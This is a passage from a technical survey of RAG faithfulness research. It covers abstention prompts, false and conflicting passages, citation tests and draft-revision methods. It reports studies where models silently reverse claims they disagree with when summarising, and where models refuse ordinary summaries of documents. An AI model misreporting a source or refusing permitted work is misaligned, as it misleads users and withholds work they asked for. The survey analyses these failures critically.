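| Right alone | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out of scope alone | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False alone | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| False and right, both orders | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

When the passage was out of scope, the instruction roughly halved the errors but also removed most of the correct answers. That loss was intended, because those answers came from the models' memory, which the instruction did not allow them to use.

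The lower accuracy with the right passage is harder to justify. Abstentions rose by less than one point, so most of the 7.4-point drop came from wrong answers, including options that the passage did not mention. Qwen3-8B answered 77.9% correctly and Qwen3-14B 81.3%, while the other four models stayed at 93% or higher. All the models had to reply with a single letter, with Qwen's reasoning mode off, so they could not work through a fairly long instruction before answering. Larger models that reason first may handle it better.

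The instruction also did little about false passages, which it was not designed to address. The false passage about Nebraska covers the right state and date, so a model that follows the instruction should answer $5.15. When the prompt contained both the false and the correct passage, the models should have abstained, but their abstention rates ranged from 7% for Qwen3-32B to 99% for Gemma 3 12B.

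For out-of-scope passages, adding the right passage to the prompt worked much better than the instruction. If the shop has a separate policy for each country, it should make sure the search system finds the customer's own policy, even if another country's policy is also in the prompt.

### Why an instruction to abstain does not catch a false passage

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested whether small models treat a false passage differently from a missing answer. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered trivia questions with five passages in each prompt. In the "missing" condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer.

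When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and the set of questions. Setiawan compared this instruction with four other methods:

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage (%) | Answered with the right passages (%) |
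|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident closed-book answer | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 |

Comparing the passage with memory caught far more false passages than the instructions did, but it also stopped the models from answering many questions even when they had the right passage. Small models often have wrong answers in memory, so a disagreement between memory and the passage is weak evidence that the passage is false.

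Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers in the misleading condition. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% gave something else and 4.3% were correct. The low share of correct answers may exaggerate how easily a false passage misleads the models. They could answer only 12% of these questions correctly closed-book, so in most cases they had no correct answer to recall.

Setiawan counted every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, including the correct ones. This is a strange standard for a faithful model, because the models were instructed to answer using only the context, and a false passage can still contain enough information to answer the question. A model that repeated the planted answer had followed its instructions. To recognise the passage as false, it would have had to violate them by using its memory.

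### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, used the opposite standard and counted an answer as correct if it followed a false passage. They gave 18 models about 1,000 school science questions, each with a long passage arguing for a wrong answer. One question was why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage claimed that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the passage.

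Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. Larger models were not reliably better at following the passage, probably in part because they have more scientific knowledge. A low score here could therefore be desirable to a developer who worries about false passages, and in *MisleadQA* the same behaviour would count as resisting a misleading passage.

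FaithEval also includes about 1,500 questions with two passages that support different answers. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one passage and William Shakespeare in the other. The prompt instructed the models to reply "conflict" if the passages disagreed. Another task removed the answer from the passage and instructed the models to reply "unknown".

| Model | Reported the conflict (%) | Reported that the answer was missing (%) |
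|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The best models were much better at reporting a conflict than a missing answer. A conflict gives a model two answers on the page to compare, but it has to rule out every sentence to establish that an answer is missing. The instruction to report conflicts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary passages without a conflict, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

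These models all date from September 2024 or earlier. In *Thomson*, a report on a model from Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on FaithEval's tasks with conflicting passages and missing answers. Their headline results are averages over many tests, so they don't show whether models have improved on FaithEval.

Related tests suggest that newer models do follow false material when told to. The models in Jeripity Venkata's trivia test did so essentially every time, though false material may override a model's knowledge of basic science less easily than its knowledge of films and books. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests models that turn short factual records into text. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged faithfulness on a five-point scale, texts based on false records scored only 0.12 to 0.15 points lower than those based on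 true ones. When Kimi K3 was the judge, the false records did not always have the lowest scores, so part of the remaining gap may come from the judge.

### When search results disagree

Web pages often disagree, although estimates vary with the definition of disagreement. Setiawan cites an estimate of roughly 25% of sets of passages retrieved from the web, and Pham Van and Tran cite an estimate of 57% of web queries.

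Most of this disagreement probably doesn't involve a true page and a false one. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses a collection of 458 questions called CONFLICTS, each with up to ten retrieved documents and a label for how they relate:

| How the documents relate | Questions | A helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Give the answer |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers |
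| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the main positions |
| Some documents are outdated | 62 | Give the newest answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false document |

The last column is a suggestion for a general assistant and differs from the paper's scoring. In the paper, the expected reply for both complementary information and conflicting opinions is "I don't know", because neither has a single agreed answer. That reply is easy to score automatically, but a person who asks whether coffee is good for the heart would learn more from a summary of the evidence on each side.

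Only five of these questions involve misinformation, so tests such as FaithEval and *MisleadQA* concentrate on a rare case. The outdated documents are closer to Wang and colleagues' out-of-scope passages, because each was once true. If a program removes the date from the top of each page before the page reaches the prompt, the model may have no way to tell which refund policy is current.

A template can also include an instruction to point out disagreements. In one prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), the model must write a short report from several documents, "consider all perspectives if they exist" and acknowledge potential conflicts. This wording suits a report better than a customer's question about a deadline, which needs one answer.

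### Obey the passage, correct it or report the conflict

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it has reason to think a passage is wrong. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that favor the passage, others that favor the model's memory, and others that present an answer from each source and let the user choose.

The best argument for following the passage is that someone usually had a reason to put it there. It may be newer than the model's training data, or it may be the only authority on the subject, such as a shop's policy on refunds. Ming and colleagues add that unsupported answers can have severe consequences in fields such as healthcare and law. Relying on the model's memory is also risky. Without a passage, Qwen3.5-35B answered 43.4% of the questions Pham Van and Tran used correctly and 44.6% incorrectly.

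The glue recipe is an obvious argument for correcting the passage. The user wanted a pizza recipe rather than a report of what a forum post said, and according to Pham Van and Tran, the model had the knowledge to correct it. But models can't be relied on to make such corrections unprompted. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests eight models on 300 false premises. Models that reliably corrected a false premise when asked about it directly often left it uncorrected when it was part of a routine task. Tests of the internals of open models suggest that they had detected the error but went along with it anyway. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines the opposite fault, silently changing a source's claim.

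Pham Van and Tran argue that any fixed rule will fail somewhere, because the best choice depends on how often the passages are right. They gave models the same questions with correct facts, missing facts, wrong facts, or both correct and wrong facts. A model's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. If f is the share of passages that are right, any fixed rule has this score:

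score = f × (score with right passages) + (1 − f) × (score with wrong passages)

With Qwen, methods that followed the passage scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method in the middle of these ranges, with scores of 68 and −65, would score about 55 if 90% of passages were right and about −25 if only 30% were. Ignoring the passages would score about −1 in both cases, so following them is better once roughly half are right. Most companies' own documents should be right well over half the time, but forum posts might not be.

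Nor does the size of a disagreement show which source is wrong. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a wrong passage shifted Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. They propose combining how reliable each source usually is with evidence about the question at hand. If one of the two sources is right:

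odds that the passage is right = usual odds in such conflicts × strength of the evidence for the passage

Suppose the shop's policy is right in 99 of every 100 conflicts with the model's memory, so the usual odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the policy. The model gives the same closed-book answer every time it is asked, and such consistency is four times as common when its memory is right as when the policy is right. The odds for the policy fall to about 25 to 1, so the model should still follow it. If the passage were a forum post with usual odds of 1 to 1, the same evidence would make the odds 4 to 1 in favor of memory.

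In Pham Van and Tran's tests, a system built on this idea scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5. Its advantage was largest when the passage was wrong but the model could answer the question by itself. In these cases, Qwen answered correctly only 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its knowledge, but 67.0% of the time when it wrote down what it knew beforehand. The gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. When they compared results across different shares of correct passages, Pham Van and Tran also gave the system the true share, which a developer would have to estimate, for example by checking a sample by hand.

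Their system states what each source supports before it settles on an answer, so it reports the conflict as well as resolving it. That would have helped with the pizza recipe, because readers could have seen that the glue came from one web page and contradicted the model's own knowledge. It would help much less with refunds. A customer who reads that the policy gives 45 days but that 30 is more usual learns nothing useful about this shop and may be less sure of the right deadline.

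## When the model misreports a source it disagrees with

It is hard to decide whether a model should correct a false passage when the user wants to know about the world, but much easier when the user only wants to know what a document claims. For example, a fact-checker might ask a model to summarise hundreds of health leaflets to find the dangerous ones. If the model replaces a leaflet's false claim with the truth, the summary looks harmless and the fact-checker misses the leaflet.

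In the cases covered here, the model changes or drops a claim from the passage, even though the passage is clear and the task is only to report it. Most tests of faithfulness check instead for content that a model has added.

### Five reports of one sentence

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that contains this invented sentence: "A ten-year study of 4,000 adults confirmed that smoking protects the lungs." The last column shows how FaithConflict, a test from the October 2026 paper *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, would score each reply.

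| Model's reply | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year study confirmed that smoking protects the lungs. | Faithful report | Faithful |
| A ten-year study confirmed that smoking protects the lungs. [Note: this contradicts established medical evidence.] | Report with a separate disclaimer | Faithful |
| A ten-year study claims that smoking may protect the lungs. | Hedged report | Unfaithful |
| I can't summarise this document because it contains dangerous health claims. | Refusal | Unfaithful |
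| A ten-year study found no evidence that smoking protects the lungs. | Silent reversal | Unfaithful |

The silent reversal is the worst of these for the fact-checker, because nothing in it suggests that the model changed the claim. A refusal is less useful than a summary, but it gives the fact-checker a reason to open the document.

FaithConflict has three other types of failure: inserting a judgement such as "falsely", adding a correction after the summary, and treating the document as fiction or satire. The bracketed disclaimer in the table passes, but a summary followed by a correction such as "However, smoking damages the lungs" fails, even though both give the reader much the same information.

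### 940 pairs of documents

The researchers built 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. Only the claim differs. In one pair, the agreeable claim is that the body breaks down mRNA vaccines within days, and the disagreeable claim is that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics (false health and science claims, and stereotypes), 248 cover plain facts and mathematics, and 306 cover contested questions in politics, history and science.

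The test covers 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some of them from partway through training. Each one summarised every document in a single sentence. The main measure is a gap:

gap = share of agreeable documents reported faithfully − share of disagreeable documents reported faithfully

Subtracting a model's faithfulness rate on disagreeable documents from its rate on agreeable ones removes the errors it would make with any document of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7% of the disagreeable ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. That was the largest of the 22 gaps. The smallest was 3.8 points, for an early checkpoint of Tulu-3, a family of open models.

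| Model | Agreeable (%) | Disagreeable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 on facts and mathematics. It was close to zero on contested questions, presumably because the models had no firm answer in memory that could conflict with the source. The gap on mathematics probably has the same cause as the conflicts in question answering, since a wrong integral is not dangerous or offensive.

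In all five open model families, the larger model had the larger gap. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* calls this a "reverse scaling law", but size isn't the only influence, since DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B and had a smaller gap.

Claude's result depends heavily on the topic. It reported 87.5% of the false health and science claims faithfully, more than DeepSeek-V3 (76.9%) or GPT-4o (64.4%), but only 25.2% of the stereotypes. I estimate from these rates that stereotypes account for about two thirds of its failures.

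The documents in each stereotype pair also differ in offensiveness, not just truth. In one pair, the first document concludes that people of all religions vary widely in their behaviour, and the second that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. A model could treat the second differently because it is offensive, regardless of what the model has learned about the facts. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a gap of 29.2 points on the stereotype pairs when the prompt asked for an answer based solely on the document, even though it followed every false sentence about films and books when Jeripity Venkata told it to use only the document.

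### Refusals and silent reversals

The gap counts a refusal and a silent reversal as equally bad, so the table separates them for the disagreeable documents. These figures come from a run without the usual opening line, "You are a helpful assistant". Omitting it made little difference to most models.

| Model | Faithful (%) | Refused (%) | Silently reversed (%) | Other failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
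| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 13.3 |

Claude has the lowest rate of faithful reports but also the lowest rate of silent reversals. Many of its other failures are visible. In the main run, for example, it openly corrected 23.4% of the false documents on facts and mathematics.

The fact-checker would therefore have good reason to prefer Claude to DeepSeek, even though Claude's gap is twice as large. Someone who needs a summary of every document, such as a historian working through racist pamphlets, might prefer DeepSeek and check its summaries by hand.

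### What preference training changes

The best evidence on where the gap comes from is a set of checkpoints from successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The final stage for these models is reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

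| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gap in final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last stage did little to reduce it. For Tulu-3 70B on safety topics, faithful reports of documents it disagreed with fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

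*Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes this as a shift from visible hedging to invisible reversal. The figures for Tulu-3 70B on safety topics do not fit that description, because hedging was rare before DPO (2.3%) and rose slightly afterwards (4.9%). Invisible reversal was already more common than hedging before DPO, and DPO multiplied its rate.

Each DPO checkpoint starts from the SFT checkpoint, so DPO training very likely caused the jump. It is less clear whether the method or the data was responsible. The researchers suggest that the preference pairs penalise answers that repeat a harmful claim, and that the model generalises this to summaries. They point out that another training method might have had the same effect with the same pairs.

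To test the role of safety training, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on Tulu-3's data, with and without the examples that a judge model labelled as safety-related. Removing those examples cut the gap on safety topics after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points. About four fifths of the gap remained, so this only partly supports the explanation. The filter may have missed some examples, but it evidently removed many, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

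Preference pairs that reward true answers over false ones could explain some of what remained. The researchers scored faithful and unfaithful reports with Tulu-3's reward model, which is trained on preference data to predict which answer people would choose. The model scored the faithful report higher in 97.4% of comparisons on contested questions, but in only 23.1% of those on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth.

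They also repeated the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 new pairs, in which the better answer was always a faithful summary of a disagreeable document. Under the same conditions, the gap was 6.3 points at the SFT checkpoint they started from, 21.6 after the normal DPO stage, and 10.7 after DPO with the new pairs. The new pairs prevented most of the usual increase, but the gap still grew. The researchers did not measure whether the change reduced safety or general ability.

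### Reasoning before the summary

In another condition, the models wrote out their reasoning before the summary. The gap widened for 17 of the 22 checkpoints, most for Llama 3.1 70B, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It narrowed for the four Tulu-3 checkpoints taken after the SFT stage and barely changed for Claude.

The paper concludes that reasoning makes the problem worse, but in several models reasoning made the most harmful failure less common. The table shows silent reversals on safety topics, where a model reverses the position of a document it disagrees with and doesn't say so.

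| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 46.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 6.2 |

Llama's gap widened because the model hedged or added a correction in 47.1% of these summaries. Both count as failures, but they give the reader a better idea of the document than a reversal does.

Claude's results show a weakness in the measure. With reasoning, Claude faithfully reported only 10.3% of the disagreeable documents, but its rate for the agreeable ones also fell, from 99.0% to 42.4%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 32 points, so it didn't reflect how much worse Claude had become at summarising. Claude often dismissed the documents as fabricated or as parodies. It was right to be suspicious, since the researchers had made up all of these studies, but the user had asked for a summary.

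A judge model also classified the reasoning of three models. In 65.1% of cases, Claude's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. GPT-4o's reasoning was neutral in most cases, but when its summary was wrong, the reasoning usually covered the document's structure and never mentioned changing the claim. A reader who knew the task could see from Claude's reasoning why its summary was wrong, but would have to compare GPT-4o's summary with the document to find the error.

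All of this concerns reasoning that a prompt requested. It may not apply to models trained to reason, whose results on the leaderboards are mixed.

### Telling the model to report only the document

The researchers then tried a stricter prompt on 15 of the checkpoints, telling the model to report only what the document states and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment about whether the claim is true or false". The table shows how often some of the models faithfully reported documents they disagreed with.

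| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Strict prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Tulu-3 8B, final model | 73.2 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 80.1 |

Ten of the 15 improved, four got worse and one did not change. (The paper counts the unchanged one among five that got worse.) In the run without the opening line, GPT-4o's silent reversals fell from 8.7% to 0.6% of disagreeable documents. The few that remained could still be serious. Given a document concluding that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, GPT-4o wrote that the research had found no evidence for this.

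*Emergent Unfaithfulness* treats these results as proof that prompts cannot solve the problem. That conclusion is fair for Claude and the Tulu-3 models, but too pessimistic for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where one added paragraph removed most of the failures.

Gemma 3 12B got worse because of the strict prompt's wording. With the plain prompt, it often reported a stereotype and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The strict prompt banned all opinions, so the disclaimers disappeared, and its faithfulness rate on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An obvious alternative is "Report the document's claims as written. If you think one is false, say so in a separate note after the summary." The researchers did not test a prompt like this, but it would keep the separate disclaimers that had worked for Gemma.

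Adjusting the internal vectors of one model, Gemma 3 27B, did change this behaviour. One direction in those vectors has phrases like "according to" at one end and words like "despite" and "unfortunately" at the other. Pushing the vectors along a direction of this kind raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. The effect collapsed when the push was about twice as strong as the best setting, so this method would need careful tuning.

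### Judges, hedges and real posts

One model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether all the summaries were faithful. Five people also labelled 100 of them, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. With no disagreements in 100, the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 3% if the sample is typical, which it may not be, because all 100 summaries came from one model. An error of 3% would matter for the smallest gaps but not for a gap of 30 points.

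The people used the same rules as the judge, so their agreement does not show that the rules are sensible. Under these rules, replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or adding "according to the document" counts as hedging. Many editors would insist on such wording for a source they don't trust, and it is close to the "in Bob's opinion" template that researchers have used to make models more faithful.

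The strict rule on hedging probably affects the results on real text most. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 short Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and counted 40.9% of the summaries as unfaithful on average. Hedging was the most common failure, at 23% to 34% of summaries. Silent reversals almost disappeared, with two in 4,592 replies, probably because an informal post makes its claim less forcefully than an official-looking study, so a model can soften the claim instead of reversing it. Here too, asking for reasoning first helped, lowering the average failure rate to 30.5%.

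Many of the checkpoints are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the newest model with full results is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. The researchers tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in a related test but got empty or unusable replies. The claim that better models are less faithful is therefore based on comparisons within older families and on one fairly recent model whose failures are mostly refusals.

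Some departures from the source are reasonable. People often share a summary without the document, and repeating without comment a claim that vaccines alter human DNA could do harm. The researchers accept such departures when a user asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, and apply their standard only when the user asks what a source says. A warning can still be useful in that case, and a separate disclaimer is the best default for most readers because it warns them without hiding what the document claims.

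### What developers' guidelines ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and silent reversal conflicts with both. The honesty rules in Anthropic's guidelines, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), apply to sincere assertions, which are claims the model makes in its own voice. A model can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, for example, because the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, a plain summary of the smoking study is honest, since the user asked what the document claims.

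A model that silently reverses a source's claim gives the user a false belief about the document. Askell and colleagues want Claude never to create false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. They also write that Claude can comply with a request "while honestly expressing disagreement", which it could do here by summarizing the document and adding a separate disclaimer.

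Their position on refusals is less definite. They do not want Claude to produce summaries that are harmful or highly objectionable, and that might justify declining to restate a stereotype. But they warn against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. In the main run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the disagreeable documents on safety topics, which seems hard to reconcile with that warning when the user only wants to know what a document contains.

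OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) supports a similar answer through its rules on instructions. A model should follow a user's request unless a higher-ranking rule conflicts with it, and should say so explicitly if it can't comply. Under these rules, a model can openly refuse to report a claim in some cases, but it can't silently reverse the claim. The rules also give quoted text no authority, so a model should normally ignore commands inside a document, but this doesn't permit it to change the document's claims. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should not steer users with an agenda but should give critical feedback when appropriate, which also suggests that a model should report the source accurately and state any objection separately.

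Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow the guidelines. FaithConflict is also a poor test of OpenAI's current rules, because GPT-4o came out more than a year before this version of the *Model Spec*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out a month after Anthropic published its constitution, so its low rate of silent reversals and high rate of refusals are more relevant. The test cannot show whether the constitution caused either.

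## Quotations, checks, decoding and training that keep answers to the passage

Some answers are unfaithful even when the prompt includes a strict instruction, so researchers have tried additional methods. A template can ask the model for quotations or citations, and a program can send the draft back for a check. Developers who run a model themselves can also change how it chooses each word, or train it to follow passages more closely.

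### Quoting before answering

A quote-first template makes the model copy out its evidence before it answers. For the refund policy, the instructions might read:

1. Copy, word for word, every sentence in the policy that bears on the question.
2. Answer using only those sentences.
3. If there are none, reply "The policy does not cover this."

The relevant sentences then appear just before the model's answer, and a program can check them against the passage with a simple text search. If the model invents a quotation about a 30-day limit, the search won't find it, and the program can reject the reply without a judge model.

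The extra text makes replies slower and more expensive. Anything the model skips in step 1, such as the condition that items must be unused, is also likely to be missing from the answer. And a text search can't show whether a real quotation supports the answer. The model could quote the 45-day sentence exactly and still apply it to faulty goods, which the policy doesn't mention.

Developers often recommend quoting the passage before answering, but direct comparisons of the same prompt with and without the quotation step are hard to find. Researchers have studied citations more. In Levy and colleagues' tests, a template that asked for a citation for each claim produced a higher share of supported claims than a one-sentence template, though the two also differed in other ways.

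### Citations that support a claim and citations that show its origin

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a typical citation template with five numbered passages. The model had to answer only from them, end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the answer was missing. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, broke the citation rule in at least one sentence in 9% to 30% of its answers across four sets of questions. The rate was highest on the set with the longest answers.

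Even with the policy in its prompt, a model can answer "45 days" from memory, and it could then add a correct citation afterwards. A customer who checks the policy will find that it supports the claim, but the citation doesn't show where the model got the number.

Khan and Bhuyan tested for citations that a model attaches after the fact, using an improved version of an earlier test by Wallat and colleagues:

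1. The model answers a question and cites a passage for each sentence.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

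| Question set | Source of passages | Sentences tested | Citation moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one citation in seven moved in the Wikipedia results, but pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The added words caused the moves, because the model always chose the likeliest next token and would have repeated its first answer exactly without those words.

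The moves are harder to interpret, because the altered passage does contain part of the claim once the program has added the words. A model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection but did not check a sample by hand. They always put the words at the end of a passage, where models may give them more weight. The test shows that shared wording affects which passage a model cites, but it does not show that 13% of ordinary citations point to the wrong source.

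Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated one. They prompted the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

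They then swapped internal vectors between the two runs. Swapping the vector for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. Swapping the vector at the answer had less effect. van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing depends largely on matching names and can happen separately from producing the answer. In their experiment, the document with the matching name was always the one with the answer, so a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital would have been a sharper test.

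Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a similar set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. The method worked much less well with several documents, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Citing only what is relevant

A search system often returns passages that are on topic but are outdated or don't help answer the question. An answer can be faithful to one of these passages and still be useless to the reader. For *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) therefore had people label over 35,000 passages for 2,366 questions. The annotators marked only 31% as answering the question. Another 26% had related information, and the rest were outdated, irrelevant or of unknown age. The annotators also wrote a full answer to each question, with citations, or noted that the passages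 didn't allow one.

GPT-4o then judged answers from eleven models. The first two columns of figures below give the share of answers that served the request and had support for every sentence. In the first column, the support could come from any passage, and in the second, only from relevant ones. "Citation F1" combines the precision and recall of a model's citations, treating the human writer's citations as correct.

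| Model | Supported by any passage (%) | Supported by relevant passages (%) | Abstained when it should (%) | Citation F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.6 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.5 | 59.4 | 27.2 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 52.9 | 31.1 | 58.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 48.9 | 25.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.4 | 36.9 | 15.2 | 58.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 16 points when only relevant passages counted, which means many of its otherwise acceptable answers used material that a careful writer would have left out. The citation scores may be too harsh, because when two passages contain the same fact, a model can lose points for citing the one the human writer didn't choose.

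All the models did much better when more of the search results were relevant. Nova Pro scored 43.9% when fewer than a third of the passages were relevant and 75.3% when more than two thirds were. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since obscure topics tend to have poorer search results. Still, the gap suggests developers should try removing irrelevant passages before spending much time on the wording of the template.

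The models were poor at abstaining. Even GPT-4o, which abstained most often on the 427 questions that the passages could not answer, answered more than two thirds of them. Needless abstentions were rare, at 3.3% or less for every model. *RefusalBench* (2025) later altered GaRAGe's passages to test abstention further. The models tested on GaRAGe are from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the distinction between relevant and irrelevant support still matters.

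A template that lets models use their memory can also make them look better at using passages than they are. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that leading models not restricted to the passages wrote answers to scientific questions that were closer to the reference answers, but did so by drawing on memory. Checks before and after the model wrote its answer grounded the answers better in the passages.

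### A second pass over the draft

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it, which can spoil parts that were right. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, tried to prevent this by telling the model what to leave alone. Their method works as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model answers a prompt that repeats the instructions and the request after the documents.
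2. **Audit.** It compares the draft with the documents and makes four lists: requirements it met, facts it used correctly, things it may have missed, and things it may have got wrong.
3. **Special check.** For some tasks, another prompt checks matters such as the format or the order of steps.
4. **Revision.** The model fixes the problems on the lists and keeps everything it marked as correct. If the new version is much shorter or loses protected content, the program returns the draft instead.

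If a draft answer reads "45 days from delivery, and the shop pays the return postage", a good audit would confirm the 45 days, flag the postage as possibly wrong, and note that the answer omits the condition about unused items. The revision would then change the postage claim, add the condition, and leave the 45 days unchanged.

Jin, Wang and colleagues used CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply long documents such as rulebooks. Tasks have an average of about 17 requirements, and an answer must meet all of them. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model. The number of tasks solved before self-refinement but not after it is calculated from the published totals.

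| Method | Tasks solved | Newly solved | Solved before, then broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 183 | – | – |
| Self-refinement | 199 | 74 | 58 |
| ContextGuard without the protected lists | 203 | 108 | 88 |
| ContextGuard | 263 | 140 | 60 |

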